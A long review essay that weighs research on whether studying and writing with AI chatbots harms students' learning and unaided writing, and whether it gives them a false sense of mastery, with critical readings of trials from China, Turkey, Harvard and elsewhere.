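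Rismanchian and colleagues checked whether college students had become faster at word problems for a reason other than AI, such as better teaching. They compared placement tests that some students take under supervision and others take at home. Only the unsupervised students got faster at word problems, as one would expect if the time saved came from AI.

The supervised tests also showed what students remembered. They included some questions that ALEKS had added at random instead of choosing them to suit the student. On these, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25 percent relative to graph problems over the same eleven quarters. A student who would otherwise get 60 percent of such questions right would get about 53 percent right. On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85 percent.

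This evidence is weaker than the evidence on study time. It comes from only 6,698 answers, and the true fall in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 44 percent. It also compares kinds of problem over time, so it can't show that the students who hurried through their word problems were the ones who later forgot how to do them. Still, few explanations that don't involve AI would account for students getting worse at word problems under supervision and much better at them unsupervised.

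### Students who learned more with AI

The best-known evidence that students can learn more with AI comes from an introductory physics course at Harvard. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) compared a custom AI tutor with lessons in which students worked on problems instead of listening to a lecture. The tutor followed the same teaching principles as the lessons. The 194 undergraduates in the trial learned significantly more from the tutor in less time, with a typical gain more than twice as large. The comparison was demanding because good lessons of this kind usually teach students more than lectures do.

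AI can help students learn even if it wasn't specially designed for that. In an experiment by Contractor and Reyes, undergraduates who studied an unfamiliar topic with off-the-shelf AI scored higher on a test they took without it. They still had the advantage a week later, so they had not merely remembered the chatbot's answers for a few minutes.

Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, had 334 university students study textbook material for an exam and rewarded good results. Some students had no AI, some could use an AI tutor only after reading on their own, and some could use it throughout. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations on average. Students who could use it throughout did better than those who had to read first, which is evidence against the common advice that students should always struggle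 alone before asking for help.

Brookings' *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring* lists four randomised trials of tutoring platforms that use AI, all of which found substantial gains. But Wang and Fan's 2025 review, which is among the most quoted evidence in AI's favour, was retracted by the journal in April 2026 because of "discrepancies in the meta-analysis", according to GovTech. The review, which Strömberg and colleagues still cite, combined many earlier studies and recommended that governments promote ChatGPT in schools and universities.

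In a randomised trial with 2,379 students at the University of Maryland, giving classes a course chatbot seemed to lower grades by 0.37 standard deviations, but the trial provides little evidence about AI tutoring. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15 percent of the students who were offered the chatbot ever used it, and about 40 percent of those used it just once. Few instructors turned on the mode that guides students towards an answer. Such limited use is unlikely to have caused so large a drop in grades.

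Good evidence is scarcer than the number of publications suggests. *The 50 Percent Problem* cites a Stanford analysis of more than 800 studies of AI in education, which found that only 20 used methods able to test cause and effect.

### Why the results differ

The design of an AI tool affects how much students learn, but it can't fully explain why the studies' results differ. The Turkish and Harvard trials fit the idea that specially designed tutors help students and ordinary chatbots harm them, but Contractor and Reyes's students learned more with ordinary AI. Fischer and colleagues found that limiting access to a tutor made it less useful.

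I think a better explanation is that AI served different purposes in these studies. The Harvard students were learning physics that was new to them, and Contractor and Reyes's students were also studying an unfamiliar topic. Both groups needed explanations, which a chatbot can provide. In Turkey, a teacher had already explained the mathematics, so the students needed practice, and GPT Base could do it for them. The same is true of the fraction problems that Liu and colleagues set, and of much of the Chinese homework.

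A student preparing for a test on medieval taxation could use the same chatbot as a tutor or to outsource her work. If she asks why English kings needed parliament's consent to raise taxes, she still has to follow the explanation and connect it with what she knows. If she then asks the chatbot to answer her practice questions, she loses the chance to find out whether she understood the explanation and to fix it in her memory.

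Students in experiments also had less reason to hand their work to AI. Contractor and Reyes's students worked in supervised sessions and had little to gain from finishing early. The Chinese students worked at home, where a chatbot saved them about 20 minutes on every assignment. Strömberg and colleagues note that free or cheap tutoring tools already exist in China, but most students in their study chose chatbots that give quick answers. The favourable trials therefore show what AI can do for students when someone else arranges how they use it, while the Chinese study is better evidence of what happens when students decide for themselves.

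Long-term AI users did much worse in the Chinese entrance exams, even though these exams decide which university a student can attend. A student may care a great deal about an exam two years away and still want to finish tonight's homework quickly, or she may not realise that the homework prepares her for the exam.

The studies also cover very different lengths of time. In Turkey the loss appeared within a single session. Strömberg and colleagues think this was because GPT Base already had the problems loaded, whereas the students in their own study took months to learn how to outsource work to general-purpose chatbots. In China the loss was small in the first month and grew until about the sixth. A one-day trial could therefore miss most of the harm a tool does in ordinary use. *The 50 Percent Problem* dismisses the Harvard trial and the one by Contractor and Reyes partly for this reason.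 This criticism is fair, but it applies equally to Liu and colleagues' 15-minute sessions, which critics of AI like to cite.

The Chinese losses may not be permanent. Among students who had used AI for five months, the estimated loss fell from about 25 percent in early 2023 to 16 percent in June 2025, possibly because students or teachers were adapting. But newer AI agents make outsourcing even easier, because they can complete a whole assignment without the student copying questions and answers back and forth.

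### What the students believed

Most of the research on learning losses can't show whether students had a false sense of mastery, because the researchers didn't record what students believed about their own ability. Strömberg and colleagues had exam marks, homework records and a survey about AI use, but no estimates by students of their own ability. Rismanchian and colleagues had answers and response times. Liu and colleagues asked people how they had used the chatbot, not how well they expected to do without it. Liu and colleagues do suggest, as a hypothesis for others to test, that people who never work alone don't find out what they are capable of.

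Some press coverage suggests that students who use AI overestimate how much they are learning. *Using AI could reduce exam scores by a fifth* (Zhang, 2026) reports the Chinese researchers' view that students may experience a deceptive sense of fluency because AI makes tasks feel effortless. The researchers may be right, but their study did not measure this. *The 50 Percent Problem* likewise says that students may have falsely believed everything was going well.

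The Chinese students took closed-book exams every month, and their marks were falling, so they had an unusually good chance to notice if they were overestimating their unaided ability. To keep an inflated view of it, they would have had to explain those marks away, perhaps by blaming hard exams or bad luck. Strömberg and colleagues suggest instead that the decline was too gradual for students to connect it with AI. A student could know that she was doing worse and be wrong only about the reason. The first-year history student is marked entirely on essays, so she has no closed-book marks that would show her a decline.

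Kestin and colleagues asked students what they thought of the AI tutor and the lessons. In an experiment by Contractor and Reyes, 88 percent of the students who used AI said it had helped them with the task. But a student's opinion of a lesson or tool is not an estimate of what she can do alone. Bastani and colleagues, whose study was in Turkey, did ask students how they thought they had done. According to Strömberg and colleagues, the students who did worse after using AI did not think they had performed worse or learned less.

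## Whether writing with AI weakens writing skill

How much using a chatbot weakens a student's unaided writing depends on which parts of the work she hands over and whether she learns from the text she gets back. Writing an essay involves several kinds of work, and a chatbot can do one of them and leave the rest to her. That makes it harder to tell what she has failed to practise than when she copies the answer to a fraction problem and skips the calculation.

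### What practice in writing trains

Before the history student writes about medieval taxation, she has to choose a question, decide which sources matter and order her points. When she drafts, she has to find words for half-formed ideas. When she revises, she has to read her paragraphs as a stranger would and notice where they are unclear or wrong.

The stages of writing overlap. A student might plan to argue that English kings asked parliament for taxes because they were weak, then get stuck on a paragraph because her best example is a strong king. Teachers who say that people find out what they think by writing have moments like this in mind. ASCD's *When Are AI Shortcuts Bad for Student Writing?*, an article for teachers, emphasizes the process of writing over the product because students learn only what they think about, and writing makes them arrange ideas for themselves.

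In the 1940s, American universities began opening writing "labs" and "clinics", where staff cleaned up students' papers before submission. *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought* (Liu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) explains that by the 1980s many writing centres had shifted their purpose from improving the text to improving the writer. Tutors now try to correct as little as possible. They might tell a student where a reader would get lost, or explain the reasoning behind a comment so that she can apply it to her next essay. They want her to be able to judge and improve her drafts without them. Her essay may end up with more mistakes than if a tutor had cleaned it up, even if she has learned more.

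The practice a student gets depends on what the chatbot does. If it writes the draft, it also does the planning, and she can only revise a text whose main decisions she didn't make. If it edits her draft, she has still planned the essay and found the words, but she gets less practice at spotting faults in her own writing. If it only comments, she has to decide what to do about each comment, much as she would with a tutor's. Liu and colleagues built a tool called Writor that comments without supplying text to copy. Thirty writing instructors, tutors and AI researchers reviewed it and rated its approach as equal or superior to that of ordinary chatbots, but the review did not test whether students who used it became better writers.

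Rummel and colleagues suggest that a student who leaves grammar and phrasing to a chatbot gains time for reading, comparing sources and revising. But she may not learn to write grammatical prose from scratch, and she needs some knowledge of the subject to use the extra time well.

Students use AI for different parts of writing. PsyPost's *How college students actually use AI for their writing assignments* describes research in which native speakers often had a chatbot summarise academic sources, while students writing in a foreign language almost never did. The foreign-language students mainly used it to polish their sentences, and they put fewer machine-generated passages into their essays. If these habits weaken skills, the native speakers would probably get worse at reading a source and picking out what matters, and the foreign-language students at phrasing.

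### Your Brain on ChatGPT

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) is the most widely discussed experiment on writing with AI. It used scalp electrodes to record the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. For three sessions, 18 used a chatbot, 18 used a search engine and 18 used no tools. In a fourth session, 18 of the participants swapped conditions, so those who had used the chatbot wrote without it and those who had used no tools wrote with it. The experiment lasted four months.

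Connectivity, a measure of how closely the activity at different electrodes is linked, was weakest in the chatbot users and strongest in the people without tools. The chatbot users also felt the least ownership of their essays and had the most trouble quoting a sentence they had just written. Kosmyna and colleagues suspect that saving effort now weakens people's thinking and learning later, an effect they call "cognitive debt".

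People will struggle to quote sentences that a chatbot wrote. The chatbot users' difficulty quoting their essays suggests that they did less composing, which is a reason to expect weaker writing later. But a person can write a good new essay without remembering any sentence of an old one. The chatbot users' low sense of ownership doesn't suggest a false sense of mastery either. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* that it may reflect how much of the essay each person created.

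The fourth session came closest to testing unaided ability, because the former chatbot users had to write alone. Their brain connectivity was reduced in two frequency bands, which Kosmyna and colleagues interpret as a sign of lower engagement. But everyone who had previously written alone now had the chatbot, so the session had no practised unaided writers to compare them with. The participants had also seen the essay questions before, and familiarity could have changed their writing and their brain activity.

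Stanković and colleagues have several other criticisms. They calculate that an experiment of this kind needs about 159 participants to have a 95 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. That is a demanding target, but 18 people would be too few even for a laxer one. Some comparisons of essays on a single topic used two to four essays per group. Kosmyna and colleagues counted the brain connections that were significantly stronger in one group than in another, but a lower count does not mean that a group's brains were less active overall. Weaker connectivity might also reflect a change of strategy or lower motivation. Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 analyses without making clear how they allowed for the false positives that so many tests would produce.

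The report of the fourth session contradicts itself about memory. According to the results section, people who had stopped using the chatbot quoted their essays more accurately than people who had just started using it, but the discussion section reports the opposite.

The clearest finding is that chatbot users were worse at quoting their essays in the earlier sessions. Stanković and colleagues accept that the difference was statistically significant but doubt that reciting one sentence is a good measure of learning. Understanding the argument matters more. The researchers who ran the study asked participants about their arguments but did not report the answers. Stanković and colleagues also note that people who used a search engine could quote their essays as well as those who had no tools. If every kind of outside help created cognitive debt, the search engine users should have done worse.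 A simpler explanation is that they still had to write their own sentences.

### Revising a draft by someone else

A student who starts from a chatbot's draft may still get practice at revising. The Thermomix paper claims that novices put less effort into revising AI texts than their own drafts, based on an experiment by Radtke and Rummel (2025). *Generative AI in academic writing*, from CAIS, the research institute in Bochum where Rummel works, summarizes the experiment and describes a narrower result.

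In the experiment, 303 learners each revised two texts, one labelled as another student's work and the other as AI's. They spent less time on the text labelled as AI's but identified as many problems and made as many changes. Learners spent less time on that text if they trusted AI more, had seen more media reports about it, or tended to put in less effort when writing with it. Neither text was the learner's own, so the experiment did not compare revising AI text with revising one's own draft. The number of changes also does not measure their depth, so learners may have revised the text labelled as AI's more superficially or just more quickly.

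Learners' experience of academic writing made more difference to their revisions than the label did. Those with more experience found more problems in both texts and revised both more extensively. They may have been more able or conscientious to begin with, but writing papers could plausibly have taught them what to look for. If so, a student who has always started from a chatbot's draft will be worse at revising it, because she has never had to solve the problems that come up in writing one. The experiment could not test this because it measured how people revised on one occasion, not how well they wrote afterwards.

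### Learning from a chatbot's example

*Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that AI can improve unaided writing. It reports three large online experiments in which American adults learned to write better cover letters. Everyone first rewrote a bad letter and had a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as "less is more" and making a text easy to navigate. In the first experiment, with 2,238 people, one group then practised on another letter with an AI tool that instantly rewrote it according to those principles, a second group practised alone, and a third didn't practise. Finally, everyone had seven minutes to rewrite a new letter without AI, with copying and pasting disabled.

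The people who had practised with AI wrote the best letters, and they were still ahead a day later. They also pressed about a quarter as many keys during practice as the people who practised alone, and said they had made less effort. Later experiments compared AI with feedback from professional editors, with a Google search for tips and examples, and with just reading a letter that AI had rewritten.

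| Practice with AI compared with | Advantage in unaided test (standard deviations) | Advantage one day later |
|---|---|---|
| No practice | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Practice alone (first experiment) | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Practice alone (third experiment) | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Google search | 0.46 | Not tested |
| Feedback from editors | 0.20 | Not tested |
| Reading an AI example | None | None |

The result in the last row explains the others. People who could read an AI-written letter but not edit it improved as much as people who used the tool. They learned from seeing the principles applied to a letter like the one they had to write, and using the tool added no measurable benefit. The history student might likewise learn from reading a chatbot's rewrite of her own clumsy paragraph, without handing in the rewrite.

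Practising alone was a weak alternative, since people who did it wrote no better a day later than people who hadn't practised at all. The comparison with editors is more impressive, because the 49 editors averaged 25 years of experience and gave each person a rewritten letter as well as comments. But AI's advantage over the editors was small, and it disappeared when other people judged which letters were more likely to win an interview.

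The scoring may also have favoured the AI groups. Lira and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate each letter on the same five principles that the AI tool was designed to apply. Its ratings agreed fairly well with human ratings of a sample, and with ratings by Claude, another company's model. People who compared pairs of letters without knowing who wrote them also preferred the AI group's, though only modestly. In the first experiment, letters by people who had practised with AI won a hypothetical interview 54 percent of the time, against 50 percent for letters by people who had practised alone.

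In the studies that Maier and colleagues cite, by contrast, people who practised with unrestricted AI did worse when they worked without it. Lira and colleagues offer a likely reason. People can see what makes a cover letter good by reading it, but they often can't learn how to solve a mathematics problem from its final answer. A history essay is somewhere in between. A student can see from a chatbot's essay how to open a paragraph or introduce a quotation, but not which sources a historian would have rejected or why the argument changed along the way. She could therefore learn style from the chatbot without learning how to decide what to argue.

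The participants also differed from the history student. About three-quarters had college degrees, nearly all wanted to improve their writing, and they had just taken a lesson in what to look for. They used the tool once, for a few minutes. Lira and colleagues say that repeated use might bring smaller benefits or even do harm. They also say that worries about AI as a crutch are justified when it replaces effort without improving how people learn.

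### What the participants thought they had learned

People who learned more from AI than they expected to would have the reverse of a false sense of mastery. Lira and colleagues showed screenshots of the first experiment to 150 people who had not taken part in it, and 65 percent predicted that practising alone would teach more than practising with AI. These predictions don't show what the people who practised with AI expected to learn. In a separate Gallup survey of 2,637 Americans aged 18 to 28, 62 percent agreed that AI makes people learn less.

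The people who practised with AI rated their writing skill about the same as the other groups did, and said they had learned about as much. But they wrote better letters, so their unaided ability had risen without a matching rise in how they rated it. This is evidence against the critics' claim, at least for a single session.

The experiment may have helped to keep participants' opinions modest. After practising, they saw feedback that suggested an improvement, and they wrote a letter alone before filling in the final questionnaire. A student who always writes with a chatbot doesn't get the chance to find out how well she can write alone.

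### What students and professional writers report

People can write with AI without thinking less. Abram Anders of Iowa State University and Emily Dux Speltz, now at Embry-Riddle, studied 38 undergraduates who took an experimental course called "AI and Writing" in 2023 or 2024. They analysed the students' reflections on their exercises and projects, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Writing with AI demands more thought from students, not less, study finds*. In one exercise, students had to make a chatbot produce something false but believable, such as an invented event or source, to learn not to mistake polished prose for accuracy.

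A journalism student found that ChatGPT's openings for news stories broke the rules of the form. The student got more useful help by explaining those rules to the chatbot and asking it to comment on an opening the student had written. This method is close to how writing centres work, but it required the student to know what a good opening looks like.

The study can't show that the course improved anyone's writing, and the researchers don't claim it did. They relied on students' own descriptions of how their thinking had changed in a course that taught them to use AI thoughtfully. The effort students described went largely into planning, checking, revising and deciding what to delegate, so a student could think hard and still get little practice at drafting. By contrast, Lira and colleagues found that their participants made less effort and wrote better afterwards, which suggests that effort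 is an unreliable sign of how much someone has learned about writing.

Professional writers have more skill to lose than students do, and their living may depend on it. *Fabula* (Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues, 2026) describes interviews and writing sessions with 42 experts who helped develop a storytelling app at Google DeepMind. The app can take over planning as well as drafting. It divides a story into scenes and each scene into "beats" (a few lines in which something important happens), and it can work out what each character wants and is hiding.

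Some of the writers objected to the assumption that one set of story structures can serve every culture. But published writers also asked for help with unfinished scripts, such as coming up with new episodes of a television series. Mirowski and colleagues describe a wider split between some prize-winning writers who work with AI and others who refuse to on ethical grounds. They also mention conflicts over creativity, agency and livelihoods.

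These opinions about what writers should hand over to AI are useful because experienced writers know which parts of the work matter to them, but they don't measure skill. A screenwriter might fear for her job while writing as well as ever, or welcome the app and slowly get worse at plotting. Mirowski and colleagues studied whether the app produced good stories and suited its users, not whether they could still write as well without it.

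### Effects over months and years

*A Perishable Ability?* (Cunha, 2025) argues that people might largely stop writing and so lose the ability. Its main historical parallel is Linear B, a script that palace officials in Mycenaean Greece used to keep records. When the palaces collapsed around 1200 BCE, writing disappeared from the Aegean until people there adopted the alphabet centuries later. Cunha thinks people today might keep reading but leave writing to machines, except perhaps for a few creative writers.

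A society can lose writing, as the Mycenaeans did, but their circumstances were very different. Only a small group of them could write, and that group stopped when the palaces no longer needed records. People who use chatbots still need texts, and someone has to judge whether those texts are right. Radtke and Rummel's experiment also raises the question of whether people can do this without practice at writing, and Cunha offers no measurements that would answer it.

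In Strömberg and colleagues' records of Chinese schoolchildren, which cover the longest period, AI users' marks fell less in Chinese than in other subjects. That might mean AI does less damage to language skills, but a mark in Chinese reflects reading as well as writing, and teenagers practise their own language all day outside homework.

None of these studies compares the unaided writing of people who used AI for weeks or months with that of similar people who never used it. Lira and colleagues followed people for one day. The study by Kosmyna and colleagues lasted much longer, but it had no suitable comparison group for the chatbot users when they later wrote without it.

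A better trial could randomly assign first-year students to write their weekly essays with or without a chatbot for a term. A few weeks later, everyone would plan and write an essay alone, and markers who didn't know each student's group would grade the argument separately from the prose. A single mark could hide the most likely harm, because after a term of reading fluent drafts, the history student might write clearer sentences but still be unable to decide what her essay should say.

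## Whether people who use AI overestimate themselves

If the history student writes no better on her own after a year of chatbot essays, she has a false sense of mastery only if she thinks she has improved. To find out, researchers would have to ask her how well she can write alone. They have more often asked AI users to rate their performance with the AI, which is also mainly what the best-known experiment on AI and overconfidence covers.

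### Twenty logic problems with ChatGPT

*Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Computers in Human Behavior*) tested people on 20 multiple-choice logic problems from the Law School Admission Test. Each problem appeared next to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, with a button for copying the problem. Participants had to send the chatbot at least one message per problem. At the end they estimated how many problems they had solved using the AI.

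The 246 people in the first study thought they had solved 16.5 problems on average, but they had solved 13.0. The researchers' comparison group, who had attempted the same problems without AI in a study by Jansen and colleagues, averaged 9.5. ChatGPT therefore seems to have raised scores by about three and a half points, and its users overestimated their scores by about the same amount. Dolan (2025) concludes in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* that the help "created an illusion of competence".

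That conclusion needs a comparison with how much people overestimate themselves without AI. In a second study, Fernandes and colleagues recruited 250 people to use ChatGPT and 250 to work alone, and promised everyone a 50-pence bonus for estimating their score accurately.

| | Believed score | Actual score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, with AI | 16.5 | 13.0 | 3.5 |
| Second study, with AI | 17.1 | 13.3 | 3.8 |
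| Second study, without AI | 13.6 | 9.7 | 3.9 |

People who worked without AI overestimated their scores by as much as people who used ChatGPT. The comparison isn't perfect, because the researchers excluded 43 people from the group without AI and only five from the group with it, nearly always for finishing too quickly. Still, the results give no reason to think that ChatGPT made anyone more overconfident. Dolan describes both groups but doesn't say how far the people without AI overestimated themselves. Aalto University, the lead researchers' institution, titled its press release *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a causal claim that the second study does not support.

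The first study seemed to show an effect of AI because a statistical model estimated its participants' bias at about twice that of Jansen and colleagues' sample, who had taken the test years earlier. But when Fernandes and colleagues collected their own comparison group, the model showed no clear difference between the two groups' biases.

### What the participants got wrong

Before they saw any problems, people in the first study expected to solve 16.0 of them with ChatGPT's help. Most of the overestimate therefore existed before they started, so it can't have come from being impressed by their own results.

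The participants also expected ChatGPT to solve 16.5 problems by itself, and by the end they had raised that estimate to 17.7. When the researchers ran GPT-4o on the test 100 times, it averaged 13.7. So the participants overestimated the chatbot's score by about four points and their own assisted scores by slightly less. The simplest explanation is that they trusted ChatGPT too much. Someone who copies answers from a source she wrongly believes is nearly always right will overestimate her score, even if she judges her own logical ability accurately.

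How people used the chatbot fits this explanation. In the first study, 59 percent described relying heavily on it, typically by pasting in the question and accepting the answer. According to Aalto University, most users rarely sent more than one prompt per question. The 246 participants sent 11,944 prompts, or about 2.4 per question, so some must have sent many more.

Fernandes and colleagues also asked people how many problems they thought they could solve without AI, which is the belief that matters most for a false sense of mastery. The average answer was 11.6 both before and after the test. If these people were about as good at logic as Jansen and colleagues' participants, they overrated their unaided ability by roughly two points, but they already did so before using ChatGPT.

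People in the second study who worked alone thought they had solved 13.6 problems, two more than the AI users in the first study thought they could have solved alone. This comparison is rough, because the samples were different and only one group had experienced the test without help. It does suggest that people can badly misjudge an assisted score without letting it affect their opinion of their own ability. But the session lasted only about 42 minutes, and the same may not be true of a student who gets good marks with AI help for a year, because she has much more encouragement to revise her opinion.

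### Weak reasoners and AI experts

The experiment is also known for the claim that AI eliminates the Dunning-Kruger effect. Fernandes and colleagues used a model that separates general optimism from the extra error that makes weak reasoners' self-estimates worse than strong reasoners'. They detected this extra error among people without AI but not among people with AI.

In the first study, the lowest-scoring group overestimated their scores by an average of 4.5 points and the highest-scoring group by 1.7. These averages contradict Dolan's interpretation that low and high scorers overestimated by similar amounts. However, luck and the 20-point limit explain some of the difference, so the researchers used a model.

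Even if the effect did disappear, AI may not have given weak reasoners better insight into their own performance. When most people take their answers from the same chatbot, a score of 12 or 15 is weak evidence of how good someone is at logic, so scores no longer separate weak reasoners from strong ones. Fernandes and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that AI may have made people "equally skilled yet unaware of their performance".

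People's confidence in individual answers was a poor guide to whether they were right, with or without AI. The researchers measured this on a scale where 0.5 means that confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, and 1 means that it does so perfectly. In the second study, AI users averaged 0.62 and the others 0.61. AI users were more confident in both their right and wrong answers. Their average confidence in wrong answers was 83 out of 100, compared with 73 for people working alone.

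People who claimed more technical understanding of AI also overestimated their scores more. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says in the Aalto press release that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". The correlation was only about 0.2 in both studies, so technical understanding accounted for about 4 percent of the differences in overestimation. The other two parts of the literacy questionnaire, on appraising AI critically and using it in practice, correlated with overestimation more weakly or not at all. People also rated their own literacy, and those who overrate their knowledge of AI may overrate their test scores too.

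### Earlier experiments on internet search

Before chatbots, psychologists had asked whether outside help changes what people think they know. In 2015, Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil had people look up explanations online and then rate how well they could explain unrelated things without looking them up. People who had searched rated themselves higher than people who had not, even though their searches had taught them nothing about the new topics. PsyPost's *Searching the internet inflates estimates of internal knowledge* reports the researchers' warning that this illusion could do harm when the internet is unavailable.

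In a 2021 paper, *People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own*, Adrian Ward reported a similar result for factual questions. After using Google to answer them, people became too optimistic about how much they would know without it, which is very close to a false sense of mastery.

In *Harder Than You Think* (2021), Fisher and Daniel Oppenheimer report eight experiments, with 2,440 people, on when people overlook the help they have had. Participants judged themselves more accurately when the help came after a delay or when they had to actively choose to get it. A delay may work because it gives people time to notice that they are stuck.

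A chatbot provides only one of these protections. The history student has to ask for a draft, which should remind her that she needed one, but it arrives within seconds. When a writing program finishes her sentences automatically, she doesn't have to ask or wait.

Chatbots may not inflate self-confidence as search engines do. People who use a search engine have to choose a page, read it and pick out the answer, and may later remember the answer as something they worked out themselves. A chatbot gives them a ready-made answer, often in reply to a request such as "explain this to me", so they may find it easier to remember that the answer came from someone else.

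### What chatbot users believe they can do alone

*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) tested whether confidence gained with a chatbot carries over to work without one. In the second experiment, 300 people each planned four events, such as a dinner party and a camping trip. Everyone planned the first and last alone. For the middle two, about half, chosen at random, also saw advice written by GPT-4. Participants rated their confidence in their own planning before and after each planning task.

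The AI group produced fuller plans for the middle events, including 56 percent of the steps in a model plan, compared with 44 percent for the others. But when they planned the last event alone, they were no more confident than people who had never seen the advice. Confidence had fallen slightly since the start, by about the same amount in both groups.

Colombatto and colleagues conclude that the advice boosted people's self-confidence on the events for which they received it. Their figures support a narrower claim, that the advice brought people's confidence levels closer together without raising them overall. Compared with similar people without AI, those who had been unsure ended up somewhat surer, and those who had been very sure ended up somewhat less so. The advice made no difference to the later confidence of people who started with average confidence.

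*Overconfidence without Understanding* provides stronger evidence for the critics. In this experiment, 102 university students predicted how well they could explain the answers to four questions, then wrote the explanations and rated them. One group first put the questions to a customised ChatGPT, which returned texts the researchers had prepared. A second group read the same texts directly, and a third read nothing. The chatbot group had the largest gap between their predictions and their later ratings, and wrote less accurate explanations than the group that read the texts directly.

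The words were identical, so getting them from a chatbot seems to have mattered. Perhaps students read a chatbot's reply less carefully than a text someone has handed them. The illusion also seems to have been easy to dispel, since trying to write an explanation was enough to change the students' minds. The history student may go a whole term without having to write one.

The best evidence for the critics comes from the Turkish trial of GPT Base, which gave answers, and GPT Tutor, which gave hints. GPT Base users did not notice that they had learned less. According to PsyPost, GPT Tutor users thought they had done significantly better on the exam than the control group, but they had not.

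Both tools widened the gap between students' believed and actual ability, but only GPT Tutor made students think they were better, which is the inflation critics have in mind. GPT Tutor's hints protected students' learning but not their judgement of it, which weakens the hope that better-designed tools will solve the problem.

Asia Research News' *Uncovering Multidimensional Effects of Generative AI on Learning* describes a study at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea. Somi Joo, Changjun Lee and Daeho Lee randomly assigned 88 university students to use GPT-4o at different stages of studying, such as understanding new concepts or solving problems. Students who used it to solve problems scored higher on a later test than students who used it only for concepts. Within the problem-solving group, however, those who usually relied heavily on AI scored lower but felt they had learned more and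 were more satisfied.

Random assignment doesn't help explain this last result, because nobody assigned the students to be heavy users. Weaker students may rely on AI more, and they often overrate themselves even without it. The pattern also comes from only part of a small sample, and students who feel they learned a lot from a session don't necessarily expect a high score. The researchers' explanation, that clear and friendly answers gave students an illusion of learning, may be right, but heavy users might have felt they learned just as much after an hour with a textbook.

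In other experiments, using AI did not inflate people's self-assessments. Contractor and Reyes's students learned more with AI but did not rate their knowledge higher. The same was true of people who practised writing cover letters with AI in Lira and colleagues' study. Together, the short experiments suggest that a session with a chatbot often changes what people can do more than what they think they can do, so whether they overestimate themselves depends largely on whether they learned anything. They may underrate their progress after a helpful session, and after copying answers they may not notice that they have made none.

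This could still produce a false sense of mastery over a year. Suppose the history student starts with an accurate opinion of her writing and expects to improve at the usual rate, as most first-year students would. If the chatbot does the work that would have improved her writing, she will gradually come to overestimate her ability, even if she never feels proud of what the chatbot writes for her.

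### Koch's decoupling model

Koch offers a more general account of how AI could mislead people about their ability. On this account, AI "decouples" a person's self-assessment from her competence when three things happen:

1. Her output improves much more than her understanding.
2. Her opinion of herself rises about as much as her output.
3. The match between her confidence and her competence gets worse, or at least no better.

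Koch treats the experiment with the law-school problems as the central evidence, but it supports the second condition less well than it first appears to. In the second study, AI users scored 3.6 points higher than people working alone, and their estimates were 3.5 points higher. But those were estimates of assisted scores, which should rise when assisted scores do. The model applies only if people think better of their own competence, and in the first study their estimates of what they could do alone did not change. Koch also writes that the gap between believed and actual scores widens with AI, but in the second study the gap was the same size with and without AI.

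The model is more useful for identifying who is at risk. Koch doesn't predict that every AI user will become overconfident. People with expertise or outside feedback should be less affected because they have another way to judge themselves. A professional novelist remembers what her unaided drafts were like, and the Chinese schoolchildren had monthly closed-book exams. The history student has neither expertise nor outside feedback, so by this model she is at risk of overconfidence.

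### How a chatbot might inflate confidence

Fluent text is one proposed cause of this overestimation. Dolan reports a suggestion that an instant, articulate explanation can make people feel they have understood something more deeply than they have. It also spares them the struggle that would normally make them realize they might be wrong.

Research on instructional videos shows how this could happen. Chicago Booth's *Easier seen than done* describes experiments by Michael Kardas and Ed O'Brien, who found that the more people watched others perform a skill, the better they thought they could perform it themselves, though their ability did not improve. A student who watches a chatbot turn her notes into tidy paragraphs may likewise come to think she could write them herself. She sees each sentence appear, but not the alternatives a writer would have had to reject.

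Long explanations may add to the effect. Koch describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues in which 301 people saw explanations of different lengths from a language model. Longer explanations made people more confident in the model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Koch infers that people may also become surer of their own understanding, because following an explanation feels much like having understood it. That is plausible, but the result Koch reports is about trust in a chatbot's answers, not people's belief that they could produce those answers themselves. Koch also cites work by von Zahn and colleagues in which people judged themselves more accurately when explanations showed them where their own reasoning differed from the AI's.

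People may also pick up confidence from the AI itself. Koch reports a randomised experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence the AI expressed. The effect lasted after the AI was no longer involved, which makes it the most relevant of these mechanisms to unaided ability, since a person could go into an exam with confidence picked up from a chatbot. Immediate feedback on people's answers weakened the effect but did not remove it.

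This mechanism could also make people underconfident. If users' confidence depends on how confident the AI sounds, a chatbot that hedges its answers could make a capable student doubt herself.

### When people become less sure

Some AI users underestimate themselves. In *Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration*, people made diagnostic decisions with AI supporting their memory, judgement or both to varying degrees. Confidence matched accuracy best among people who had no help. People became overconfident when they handed over only judgement and underconfident when they handed over both memory and judgement.

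Heavier reliance on AI therefore didn't always lead to more overconfidence. One possible reason is that people who still remember the facts themselves feel they are taking part in the decision, while people who have handed everything to the AI have little of their own to feel confident about. If so, a student who supplies the sources and has the chatbot argue from them could be more prone to overconfidence than one who only pastes in the question.

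Confidence also affects whether people use AI. In Colombatto and colleagues' first experiment, 200 people could choose whether to see the AI's advice, and they asked for it on 81 percent of events. Those who were less sure of their own planning asked more often. Koch cites a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, which similarly found that people who overestimated their own competence tended to rely on AI too little.

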